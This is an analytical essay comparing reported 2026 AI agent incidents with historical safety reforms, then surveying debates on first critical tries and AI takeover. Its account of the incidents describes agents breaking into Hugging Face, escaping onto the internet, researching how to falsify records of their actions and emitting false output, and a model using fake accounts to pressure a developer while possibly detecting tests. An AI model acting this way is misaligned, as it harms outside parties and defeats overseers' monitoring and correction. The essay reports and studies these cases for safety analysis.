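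Some readers of the version on the web forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, found these terms unacceptable. One argued that OpenAI's power to redact the report and refuse future access meant nobody should call it independent, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another pointed out that the AI doing the reading tended to sympathize with the agents. If agents were seriously trying to deceive people, using a closely related model to investigate them could fail badly.

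METR can partly answer doubts about its independence. OpenAI invited the team back twice after METR found that its data was incomplete, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and removed nothing METR considered important unless the report says so. METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and says this affected its editing but not its conclusions. Most members of the Apollo board worked for NASA, and their findings were still harsh. But Congress could question NASA's managers in public, while METR had no way to compel OpenAI to answer.

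The US Senate has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk. The institute wants to help companies agree on good practice but is not seeking to impose requirements.

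### How much the race slowed

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the August one covered only part of its work. The Apollo 1 fire delayed the first crewed Apollo flight by almost 20 months, but comparing the two directly is unfair to OpenAI because AI companies release new models much more often than NASA launched new spacecraft. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that rate, a rival could release two models in 25 days.

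The pauses left no obvious gap in releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about three months after it decided that an early Astra model might be critically dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. But release dates are a poor measure of a slowdown, because a company may have done most of a model's training months before releasing it. The delay to OpenAI's largest run might not show up in releases until 2027, and nobody knows what the companies would have released without the incidents.

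There is better evidence that safety became more expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring takes a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, because much of the company's work falls outside the system. The August announcement says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays", but gives no figure for monitoring before July or for the number of people working on safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety.

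A company that slows down alone faces these drawbacks while its rivals catch up. But companies that agree to slow down together can face legal risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

### Warning shot or near miss?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, published *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* the week the investigation came out. She called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Events since then give some support to her view that it was a major warning shot. The attack showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate to break into a well-defended company, but people could still stop them, and OpenAI responded within weeks.

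Others might see an ordinary security incident that the industry soon recovered from. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that misled agents. It found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Some LessWrong readers wanted to retire ExploitGym after METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be attacked in the required way.

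Retiring the test would address only one part of the problem, a little like blaming the Thresher's loss on one pipe joint. The agents that tried to escape in May were working on other tasks, and the model that escaped in September was answering a research question. ChatGPT's safeguards are also less reassuring than they seem, because the most capable models exist inside a company's research network before they reach any customer. The British institute similarly warns that risks are now emerging during development.

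The incidents may have been too mild to change a technology race. The Apollo 1 and Challenger disasters killed astronauts the public knew by name, and investigators could question NASA's leaders in public. Four stolen code repositories and a false police tip do not create that kind of pressure. Under the strict workplace definition, a near miss causes no harm. The Hugging Face incident did real harm, so it was more than a near miss, but it was much closer to one than to the loss of a crew.

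It would be encouraging if developers made lasting reforms after events like these, without anyone dying first. OpenAI responded more quickly than most of the reformers did after the Comet and the Thresher, and its second round of changes corrected faults in the first. But its response is only a few months old, and the Navy began to postpone parts of SUBSAFE about three years into the program. OpenAI has not yet had to keep its new rules through a long period without an embarrassing escape.

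The investigation suggests one reason later warnings might be harder to interpret. METR could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote out their reasoning in fairly clear English and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But they also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false output. The cases METR saw were small and easy to spot, and it found no sign that agents had rewritten the main record afterward.

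## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Comet, the Thresher and Apollo 1 are the usual examples of safety reform after a disaster. The table compares them with two programs that closed, the airship R101 and Cruise's robotaxis, and with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| | Comet, 1954 | Thresher, 1963 | Apollo 1, 1967 | R101, 1930 | Cruise, 2023 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
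|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Boeing and Douglas | Soviet navy | Soviet space program | The airship R100 | Waymo | Other frontier developers |
| Prior warnings | Specialists doubted existing fatigue tests | Pipe joints failed on other submarines | Fires in oxygen chambers | Unfinished trials, doubts among staff | None known for this fault | Agents reached the internet in May |
| Harm | 56 killed in two crashes | 129 killed | 3 killed | 48 killed | One pedestrian hit and dragged | Stolen data and code |
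| Time to find a cause | Over 5 months from the first crash | Still in dispute | Source of ignition never found | Probable cause within 7 months | About a month | 9 days to trace the attack to OpenAI |
| Main reform | Fatigue tests on a separate cabin | SUBSAFE | Safer cabin and launch pad, independent safety office | None | Recall and new software | Wider monitoring, offline training |
| Delay or cost | Over 4 years without airline service | Over $500 million by 1967 | Almost 20 months, over $400 million | End of British airships | End of the robotaxis, after $10 billion of investment | About 25 days of pauses |
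| Did the reform last? | Apparently, but it did not cover aging aircraft | Partly deferred within 3 years, lax by the 1980s, then tightened | Equipment did, working practices did not | No reform to last | Program closed 14 months after the accident | Too early to tell |
| Who else learned? | Rival manufacturers | NASA had it as a model | Nobody, clearly | Few, if any | Waymo and regulators could | Anthropic made a similar change after its own incidents |

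The scale of the response had little to do with the number of deaths. Three deaths held up the Moon program for almost 20 months, while an accident that killed nobody helped end Cruise.

### How the usual story holds up

Serious safety spending sometimes starts before a disaster. Before their accidents, de Havilland tested the Comet's cabin beyond what the rules required, the Navy had an ultrasonic test for pipe joints, and NASA was removing flammable material from Apollo cabins. The Manhattan Project's physicists, Rickover's reactor engineers and the planners of the lunar quarantine also began safety work without waiting for the disaster they feared.

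As with the lunar quarantine, organizations rejected safety measures mainly because of the delay they would cause, whether to the Thresher's return to sea or to the Apollo schedule. Once a disaster had grounded the fleet, safety work caused little or no further delay. The Comet fits this pattern poorly, because de Havilland's engineers were willing to take the time but did not know enough.

There is better evidence that the disasters caused much of the reform that followed. There is little sign that anyone was planning the Navy's emergency ballast system or NASA's full-scale fire tests beforehand. But fatigue rules, the procedure for driving a submarine on leftover reactor heat and a better Apollo hatch were already in development, and the disasters gave people the power to insist on them.

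The weakest claim is that the reforms lasted. Changes to equipment lasted longer than changes to habits. An outward-opening hatch still works after people forget the fire, but the quality of an inspection depends on who does it. At both NASA and the Navy, discipline had slipped within about 20 years.

### What reactive reform depended on

The reforms depended on five conditions: the harm stopped by itself, evidence survived, engineers had a remedy, the organization could halt its operations, and someone had the authority to impose a change. These conditions are easy to overlook because the famous cases met nearly all of them.

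The Comet crashes, the sinking of the Thresher and the Apollo fire were over before investigators began work, so they could take months without the failure itself getting worse. The danger could still return if people kept using the same type of machine, as it did when BOAC put the Comet back into service. The AI incidents of 2026 were different because a failure could still be under way when people found out about it. In September, OpenAI's escaped research model kept running for two and a half hours after people knew about the escape.

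A second copy of the machine was often as useful to investigators as the wreckage. Farnborough's engineers found the Comet's weakness by testing an aircraft that had never crashed. The Navy learned about ice in the Thresher's air lines from its sister ship, and NASA took apart a spacecraft almost identical to the one that burned. Wreckage helped confirm what had happened. Investigators would have had a much harder time if the machine had been the only one of its kind.

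Reform also required a feasible remedy. Thicker metal, welded pipes and nitrogen on the launch pad were ordinary engineering in their day. The R101's designers had no such fix for an airship that was too heavy for the trip to India, which made it easier for a government short of money to give up.

The cases differ in how far operations could be halted. NASA could stop flying astronauts altogether, but the Navy could not keep its whole submarine force in port during the Cold War. It limited the submarines' depth instead, which left the Scorpion at sea with its safety work unfinished.

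The British government had the authority to withdraw the Comet's certificate, and George Low had the final word on every change to the Apollo spacecraft. Authority is probably the easiest condition to fake, since a legislature can pass a safety law without giving anybody the means to enforce it.

### Two laws for steamboat boilers

The United States did this with its first federal safety law, which addressed steamboat boiler explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reconstructs the record for the Mississippi and the other western rivers.

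Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. To save time, crews kept up steam while passengers got on and off, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Many of the engineers in charge had only a few months' training.

After a boiler explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But apart from publishing the report in its own journal, the institute printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

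Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no standard to apply. Their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but hardly anyone sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

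The second law, in 1852, was much more specific. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law capped the working pressure and required a safety valve in a locked case, so crews could not tamper with it. Inspectors now worked for a federal service, could order changes, and licensed engineers and pilots.

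*Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted. That is hard to reconcile with the figures from Langlois and colleagues, which imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The larger number may include deaths on eastern waters or from other kinds of accidents.

A simple average of their yearly figures makes both laws look successful:

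| Period | Deaths from explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1831–1837, before the first law | 0.17 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 0.09 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 0.03 |

But travel had been getting safer since before the first law. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, they found no measurable effect of the 1838 law. Their estimate for the 1852 law implies that it cut explosions by about 65 percent relative to the trend. They calculated that without the 1852 law, the explosion rate in 1853 would have been more than four times the actual rate. By 1860 it would have been less than twice the actual rate, so the law partly brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway.

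Even the second result needs some caution, because the analysis has only 36 yearly observations. Better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time, and in 1849 the government had printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research did more for safety than federal rules. But when they reran the analysis with the law dated to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, which is some evidence that the law itself mattered.

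The 1838 law followed a terrible accident, and good research on the danger was already in print. But the law did not provide inspectors who knew what to require and were not paid by steamboat owners. Congress took 14 years to correct this. Boiler explosions on the western rivers killed more than 1,500 people in that time, according to figures from Langlois and colleagues.

### Do organizations learn more from failure?

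Researchers have studied industries with enough failures to count, because a handful of famous disasters can't show how organizations usually behave. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, reviewed more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

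Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If the decline continued at the same rate, half of the lessons from a failure would be gone in about six years and 90 percent in 20. Complacency set in at NASA and in SUBSAFE on roughly that timescale, though two cases are a weak test.

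*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a serious problem with the usual way of testing whether organizations learn from experience, which is to predict each result from an organization's running totals of successes and failures. The researchers simulated 1,000 attempts with a constant 1 percent chance of failure, so there was no learning to detect. The method still indicated learning, and it did so repeatedly when they reran the simulation.

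This happens because of how the attempts are counted. Sorting them by how many failures came before them produces groups that are each a run of successes ending in one failure, though the last group may have no failure. Within a group, failure therefore always comes when the count of successes is highest. This makes successes appear to raise the risk of failure and past failures appear to lower it again.

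The same researchers examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. With the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method produced in random data. With a method that avoids this problem, the researchers found no sign of learning. If anything, a patient was slightly more likely to die within a day of surgery if the previous patient at that hospital had. But a transplant death rarely leads to anything like the Apollo investigation, so this result may not apply to disasters.

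The critique doesn't refute the rocket study, but it makes both the reported learning and the 89 percent figure less certain. The critique also lists an airline study, *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002), among those with a similar design. *Learning from Complexity* is less vulnerable to the critique because it counted events over the previous three years instead of an airline's whole history, and its main finding concerns the variety of accidents more than their number.

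Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and scored each airline on how varied its causes had been. Airlines with more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety across events was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four.

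An executive gave the example of an airline where a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft and, in a separate accident, a maintenance crew forgot to put covers back on the engines. The two mistakes had so little in common that managers looked for an underlying cause. They found that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had hurried everyone involved.

This supports the view that the Navy and NASA reformed more widely because nobody could trace the Thresher's loss or the Apollo fire to one broken part. But the airline study does not directly test unexplained disasters, and the largest carriers did not benefit from variety. Airlines with many types of aircraft improved as the whole industry gained experience, possibly because they were better at learning from other companies' accidents.

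The study offers little support for the idea that airlines learn more from worse accidents. Airlines whose recent events had been more severe tended to have higher accident rates afterward, although those with few types of aircraft tended to have lower rates. Airlines that have severe accidents may simply be more dangerous to begin with, so neither result is strong evidence of what airlines learned from any one disaster.

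### Why near misses teach so little

Organizations could reform before anyone died if they learned as much from near misses as from disasters, but the experiments of Dillon and Tinsley (2008), some of them with NASA staff, are discouraging. Participants judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project had gone well. Those who knew about a lucky escape also made riskier choices afterward, because the escape made the danger seem smaller.

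In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation at launch but completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. Foam came off again the next year and destroyed Columbia. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business. The two launches had revealed much the same hazard, but people had counted the first as a success.

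The Navy seems to have made the same mistake when it trusted pipe joints that had survived earlier dives. OpenAI seems to have made it too when it continued its tests after the June alert, although it is not clear how the people who handled the alert understood it.

### Waiting or deploying in a race

People may also understand a danger well and still decide to run the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when this makes sense. In the model, two rival states are developing a powerful technology. Each starts with limited knowledge of the technology and has some chance of learning more in every period. Each must choose whether to deploy it now or wait to understand it better.

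A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. A state that waits until it has mastered the technology can deploy it without risk, if its rival hasn't already won.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins the race, and every state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which they call enmity. Even bitter rivals in this model would therefore rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

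Take two states that are level. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected loss is half the enmity. If one state tries the weaker version now, the attempt may settle the race, by victory or by disaster, or it may fizzle and leave things as they were. Trying it is better than waiting when:

chance of disaster < chance that the attempt settles the race × enmity ÷ 2

Suppose an attempt has a 50 percent chance of settling the race. If losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, a state will accept any risk of disaster below 7.5 percent. If losing is 60 percent as bad, it will accept up to 15 percent. Neither state is foolish to accept these risks, but both would be safer if they could trust each other to wait.

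In the main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind holds back if it isn't very capable or if the rivalry is moderate. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Its attempts are riskier because it knows less, but it will probably lose if it waits.

The Soviet Union's decision to fly Soyuz 1 after it had lost its lead in space looks like a gamble of this kind. So does the R101's departure for India after the R100 had flown across the Atlantic and back. The Comet is again an exception, because de Havilland was ahead.

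*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

In the model, states can become safer only by waiting, which fits the historical cases, where people resisted delay more than expense. But states in the model also know exactly how risky each choice is, while NASA's managers did not recognize that the Apollo 1 rehearsal was dangerous. Changing the managers' incentives would not have helped much until someone made them aware of the danger.

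### How a disaster could change the choice

In the model, a disaster ends the game, so explaining what happens after a survivable one requires going beyond the model. The most obvious change is that people would raise their estimate of the risk, as with Fudenberg and Koh's two firms. If both rivals raised theirs from 5 percent to 10, those in the lower-enmity example would stop deploying and wait, because they would accept at most 7.5 percent. Those in the higher-enmity example would carry on, because their limit is 15 percent. The same disaster could therefore halt a race between commercial rivals but hardly slow one between enemies.

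Both sides also have to hear about the disaster. The Soviet Union hid Valentin Bondarenko's death in an oxygen fire, so NASA had no chance to revise its view of the danger. If only one side becomes more cautious, it may fall behind and, according to the model, become more willing to gamble. A single company that pauses, even for good reasons, could later face the same effect.

Repairs can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, states can hold back from using the most powerful version of the technology they can build if each use carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Below about 17 percent, they always use it. A repair that cut the risk per use from 21 percent to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using a version they had avoided.

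The Thresher's designers did something similar when they relied on dependable engines and made the ballast tanks smaller. In the model, a repair is sure to help only if the states would use the most powerful version even without the repair, or if it makes that version so much safer that the added danger from wider use doesn't outweigh the gain.

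## If the first serious AI failure cannot be recovered from

In 2002 Bostrom used the term existential risk for a danger that could destroy or permanently cripple humankind, and thought society was badly prepared for such risks. People learned to handle epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by living through many of them, but nobody has seen an existential disaster, so our fears may not match the danger. Prevention also protects everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so he expected markets to provide too little of it.

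One of the many dangers Bostrom listed was a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky later argued that superintelligence could not be made safe the way new technologies usually are, by trying them and fixing what breaks.

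### The first critical try

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of his argument in a list of dangers he published in June 2022. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, quotes the main passage at length. The argument has four steps:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI system that could kill or permanently overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned, it may do so, and then nobody can correct the mistake.
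3. Developers therefore have to make it safe using only what they learned from weaker systems.
4. Much of what they learned from weaker systems may not hold for the stronger one.

The argument is compatible with learning from experiments. Yudkowsky wrote that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. He also thought that if people could go back four years and try again after each fatal mistake, they would work out within a century which ideas were right.

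The argument depends mostly on step 4. A new bridge also has to hold the first time traffic crosses it, and it nearly always does, because engineers know how steel and concrete behave under load. If developers could predict a powerful AI system's behavior equally well from earlier systems, having only one try would be far less frightening.

### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses three failures to explain what it is like to have only one try.

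The Viking 1 lander operated on Mars for six years. Nobody could go there to repair it, so engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The engineers had planned to correct mistakes by radio, but this mistake cut the radio link. A developer that plans to shut down or retrain a misbehaving AI system faces the same problem, because a failure could disable the controls needed to correct it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, although someone could still stop the run by hand.

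The Mars Observer's engineers had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in, and an excellent knowledge of the physics. But their tests on Earth did not reproduce eleven months of vapor leaking and collecting in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand how their systems work internally far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel, so he expects a larger gap between how the systems behave in tests and how they behave in use.

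France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because their commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops into place. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes faster than the French could respond, and France fell.

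Yudkowsky uses France's defeat in 1940 to answer people who say that developers will get many tries because most AI mistakes will be small. French soldiers could lose a skirmish and fight again the next day, but France could not go back to 1929 and extend the Maginot Line. Experience from the previous war helped less than it should have, because it had made the generals confident about the wrong things.

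These examples show that serious people can fail at a project they get to attempt only once, but not how often they do, since Yudkowsky chose the examples because they failed. Even so, his examples include successes. Viking 1, the first spacecraft the United States tried to land on Mars, landed safely and far outlasted the 90 days NASA had planned. The Germans also had only one try at invading France, and they succeeded.

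### What Christiano and Carlsmith replied

Paul Christiano, who helped create the method of training AI systems on human feedback, objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected the second claim. He expected researchers to learn a lot by trial and error on weaker systems, as engineers do in other fields.

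Readers of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argued at length about whether this was fair. One said that Yudkowsky had always been asking whether people would learn enough, and that Christiano had answered a different question. The reader compared the exchange to someone asking whether they will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money. Another reader went back to the 2022 list and concluded that Christiano had exaggerated only mildly, because the list was so negative about evidence from weaker systems.

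Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that having only one try is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. His example was the first sip from a bottle of water. It is a critical try, because the water could be poisoned and the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Before the first atomic test, physicists tried to show that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

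Carlsmith also noted that people can learn from failures that fall short of a catastrophe. They might catch an AI system trying to take over, for example, and study how it happened.

His example of success is the Moon landing, a very complex project that worked the first time. People manage this by practicing where the stakes are lower and the conditions are similar enough. Two months before the landing, the Apollo 10 crew flew a lunar module to within about ten miles of the Moon's surface. Lessons from the launch pad fire, a failure that the program had survived, also helped the first landing succeed.

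An equivalent rehearsal for AI would need a system very similar to the dangerous one, placed where it could do no harm but behaving as it would if it had real power. Carlsmith thinks the fear that no such rehearsal is possible is a core part of the worry about first critical tries. But he treats it as a separate claim that needs its own defense, because having only one try does not imply that a rehearsal is impossible.

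### Decisive strategic advantage

To say when the first critical try would come, Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI systems that have it try. Until AI systems have this advantage, people are safe from a takeover because an attempt would fail. Once they have it, people are safe only if the systems don't make the attempt. He describes four kinds:

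| Kind of advantage | What could lead to disaster | Can people avoid giving AI systems this advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over alone | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents work together to take over | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without working together | Harder still, because keeping them from communicating is not enough |
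| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without working together | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single AI agent will ever get a unilateral advantage, and he thinks this is worth working toward. This outcome would require power to stay spread out as AI improves and defenses to keep up with attacks.

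But the defenses may themselves be AI. A company might need a superintelligent system to protect it from a superintelligent hacker, or to supervise an assistant whose work none of its staff can understand. These agents would restrain one another, but together they could overpower everyone else. People and software that doesn't pursue its own goals could do some of this work, but Carlsmith still finds the problem worryingly hard to avoid.

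He suggests that stopping agents from communicating unobserved might help for a while, because they could not coordinate even if their combined power were enough to take over the world. This is hard to do. OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart in July 2026, though those agents were nowhere near capable of a takeover.

Many AI agents could try to seize power at the same time without communicating. A war or natural disaster could weaken society enough to give them all reason to try, or one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. If two agents escaped six months apart, people could deal with the first before the second got going, but they might not manage this if both escaped in the same week.

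The table makes the threshold look sharper than it would be. An AI system's chance of succeeding at a takeover would probably rise gradually from one model to the next, so there might be no clear first moment of danger. Carlsmith warns that people might not know when the first critical try was happening. There might also be later critical tries, because developers could follow a safe system with a stronger one.

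Some readers thought his definition too narrow. One argued that people could lose control before any AI system gained such an advantage, by starting a process they were unable or unwilling to stop. For example, a business that depends on AI systems for everything might keep them running even if nobody was happy with the results.

Another reader distrusted the whole exercise. He suggested that people in the past would have been alarmed to hear that everyone would one day carry an AI agent on their phone and rely on it to find the grocery store. He thought people can learn what AI agents will do only by studying real ones, and may understand them well enough by the time a takeover is possible. This assumes that understanding of AI agents improves as fast as their capabilities.

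### How much carries over

The dispute is mostly about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of a system that could take over. One reader complained that nothing in Yudkowsky's essay could settle that question.

A commenter on the essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares two space launches. Sending astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten earlier ones is barely a first try, because only the astronauts are new, while launching a rocket into orbit when nobody has reached space is very much a first try. He expects dangerous AI to be closer to the second, for several reasons.

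New AI models usually differ from older ones in many ways at once, because developers combine many small improvements and train at a larger scale. A capable system could also work out whether it was being tested or was in charge of a real project. Even an honest system might change once it had real responsibility. In his example, copies of a system running a research program would constantly discuss strategy and philosophy with one another, and might come to want something different from what they wanted in testing.

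He thinks AI differs from almost every other kind of engineering because an AI system can recognize a test. Spacecraft software would pose a similar problem if it had a switch that was always on during tests and off whenever astronauts were aboard. If the switch affected many other parts of the program and the engineers couldn't read the code, they could run thousands of successful tests without learning much about how the software would behave in flight. De Havilland's flawed fatigue test misled its engineers by accident, and they could eventually find out why, but a system that behaved well only when observed might mislead its testers every time.

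Mistakes can also stay hidden without deception. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had treated one form of the lithium in the fuel as almost inert, but it added greatly to the explosion. They made this mistake despite being experts in a field with good theories and earlier tests.

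There are also good reasons to expect lessons to carry over. One reader pointed out that any given kind of misalignment could appear early or only late. If it appears early, researchers can study it in systems that people can still control, though this helps only if the early version resembles the late one. If it appears only late, the earlier systems will be free of it, and people can use them for a great deal of safety work first, provided developers take the time.

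Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, holds a similar view. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. Researchers can use them to test alignment methods, strengthen society's defenses and speed up safety research. How much this helps depends on how much time is available, how well people use it and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Marks complained that Yudkowsky often explains why such preparation could fail but rarely engages with the best reasons to expect it to work.

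Experience in 2026 has not settled the matter. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being tested. If training was the reason, the lesson might carry over to stronger systems, but if the models were detecting the test, the testers' main tool was becoming less reliable.

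Researchers could get around this if they could read a model's intentions from its internal activity. The commenter from the AI Futures Project puts much of his remaining hope in such methods, because they could catch a fatal failure while people could still correct it. Someone replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would catch up, and would fail later. The reply somewhat overlooks that detection would give people evidence to show regulators and rivals, but a race could lead a company to ignore a warning for this reason.

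### Why the risk is low for now

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that judged that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

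The review was fairly light and relied entirely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If they are right, people are safe from these models because the models aren't capable enough to do serious harm. That protection weakens as models become more capable, so alignment and safeguards would have to improve just to keep the risk where it is. Carlsmith made the related point in 2024 that a developer relying on a system's inability to do something is also making a critical try, because being wrong about what the system can do would be disastrous.

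One argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also depends on how much carries over from earlier models. It holds that experience with those models makes it unlikely that the new ones have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects them in most situations. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Both are among the main reasons people like Yudkowsky give for expecting experience with weaker systems to mislead.

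Christiano, who had stressed how much people could learn from weaker systems, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If the risk stayed at 10 percent a year, it would total about 27 percent over three years.

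These numbers are one expert's judgment, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. But Christiano has an unusually good view of the industry. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and wrote then that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that Christiano found the previous three to six months extremely alarming. Christiano said he had seen roughly the signs he would expect shortly before something really bad happened.

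His warning is consistent with what he wrote in 2022. He expected people to learn from weaker systems, and he has learned from them that the situation is getting worse. But developers in a race may not act on the same evidence in time.

He also described how a takeover could make it hard to learn anything. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported his concern that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. The investigators of the Comet and Apollo 1 disasters had to interpret wreckage, whereas an AI could actively try to confuse the people investigating it.

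### Handing the research to AI systems

Many people who hope to avoid a catastrophe expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research. People would make one generation of AI trustworthy, and that generation would work out how to make the next one safe. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who sees most of the hope in this plan pointed out that it makes the first critical try harder to identify. That try could be the whole handover of research to AI, the first moment when the AI systems could take over if they conspired, or the superintelligence they later build.

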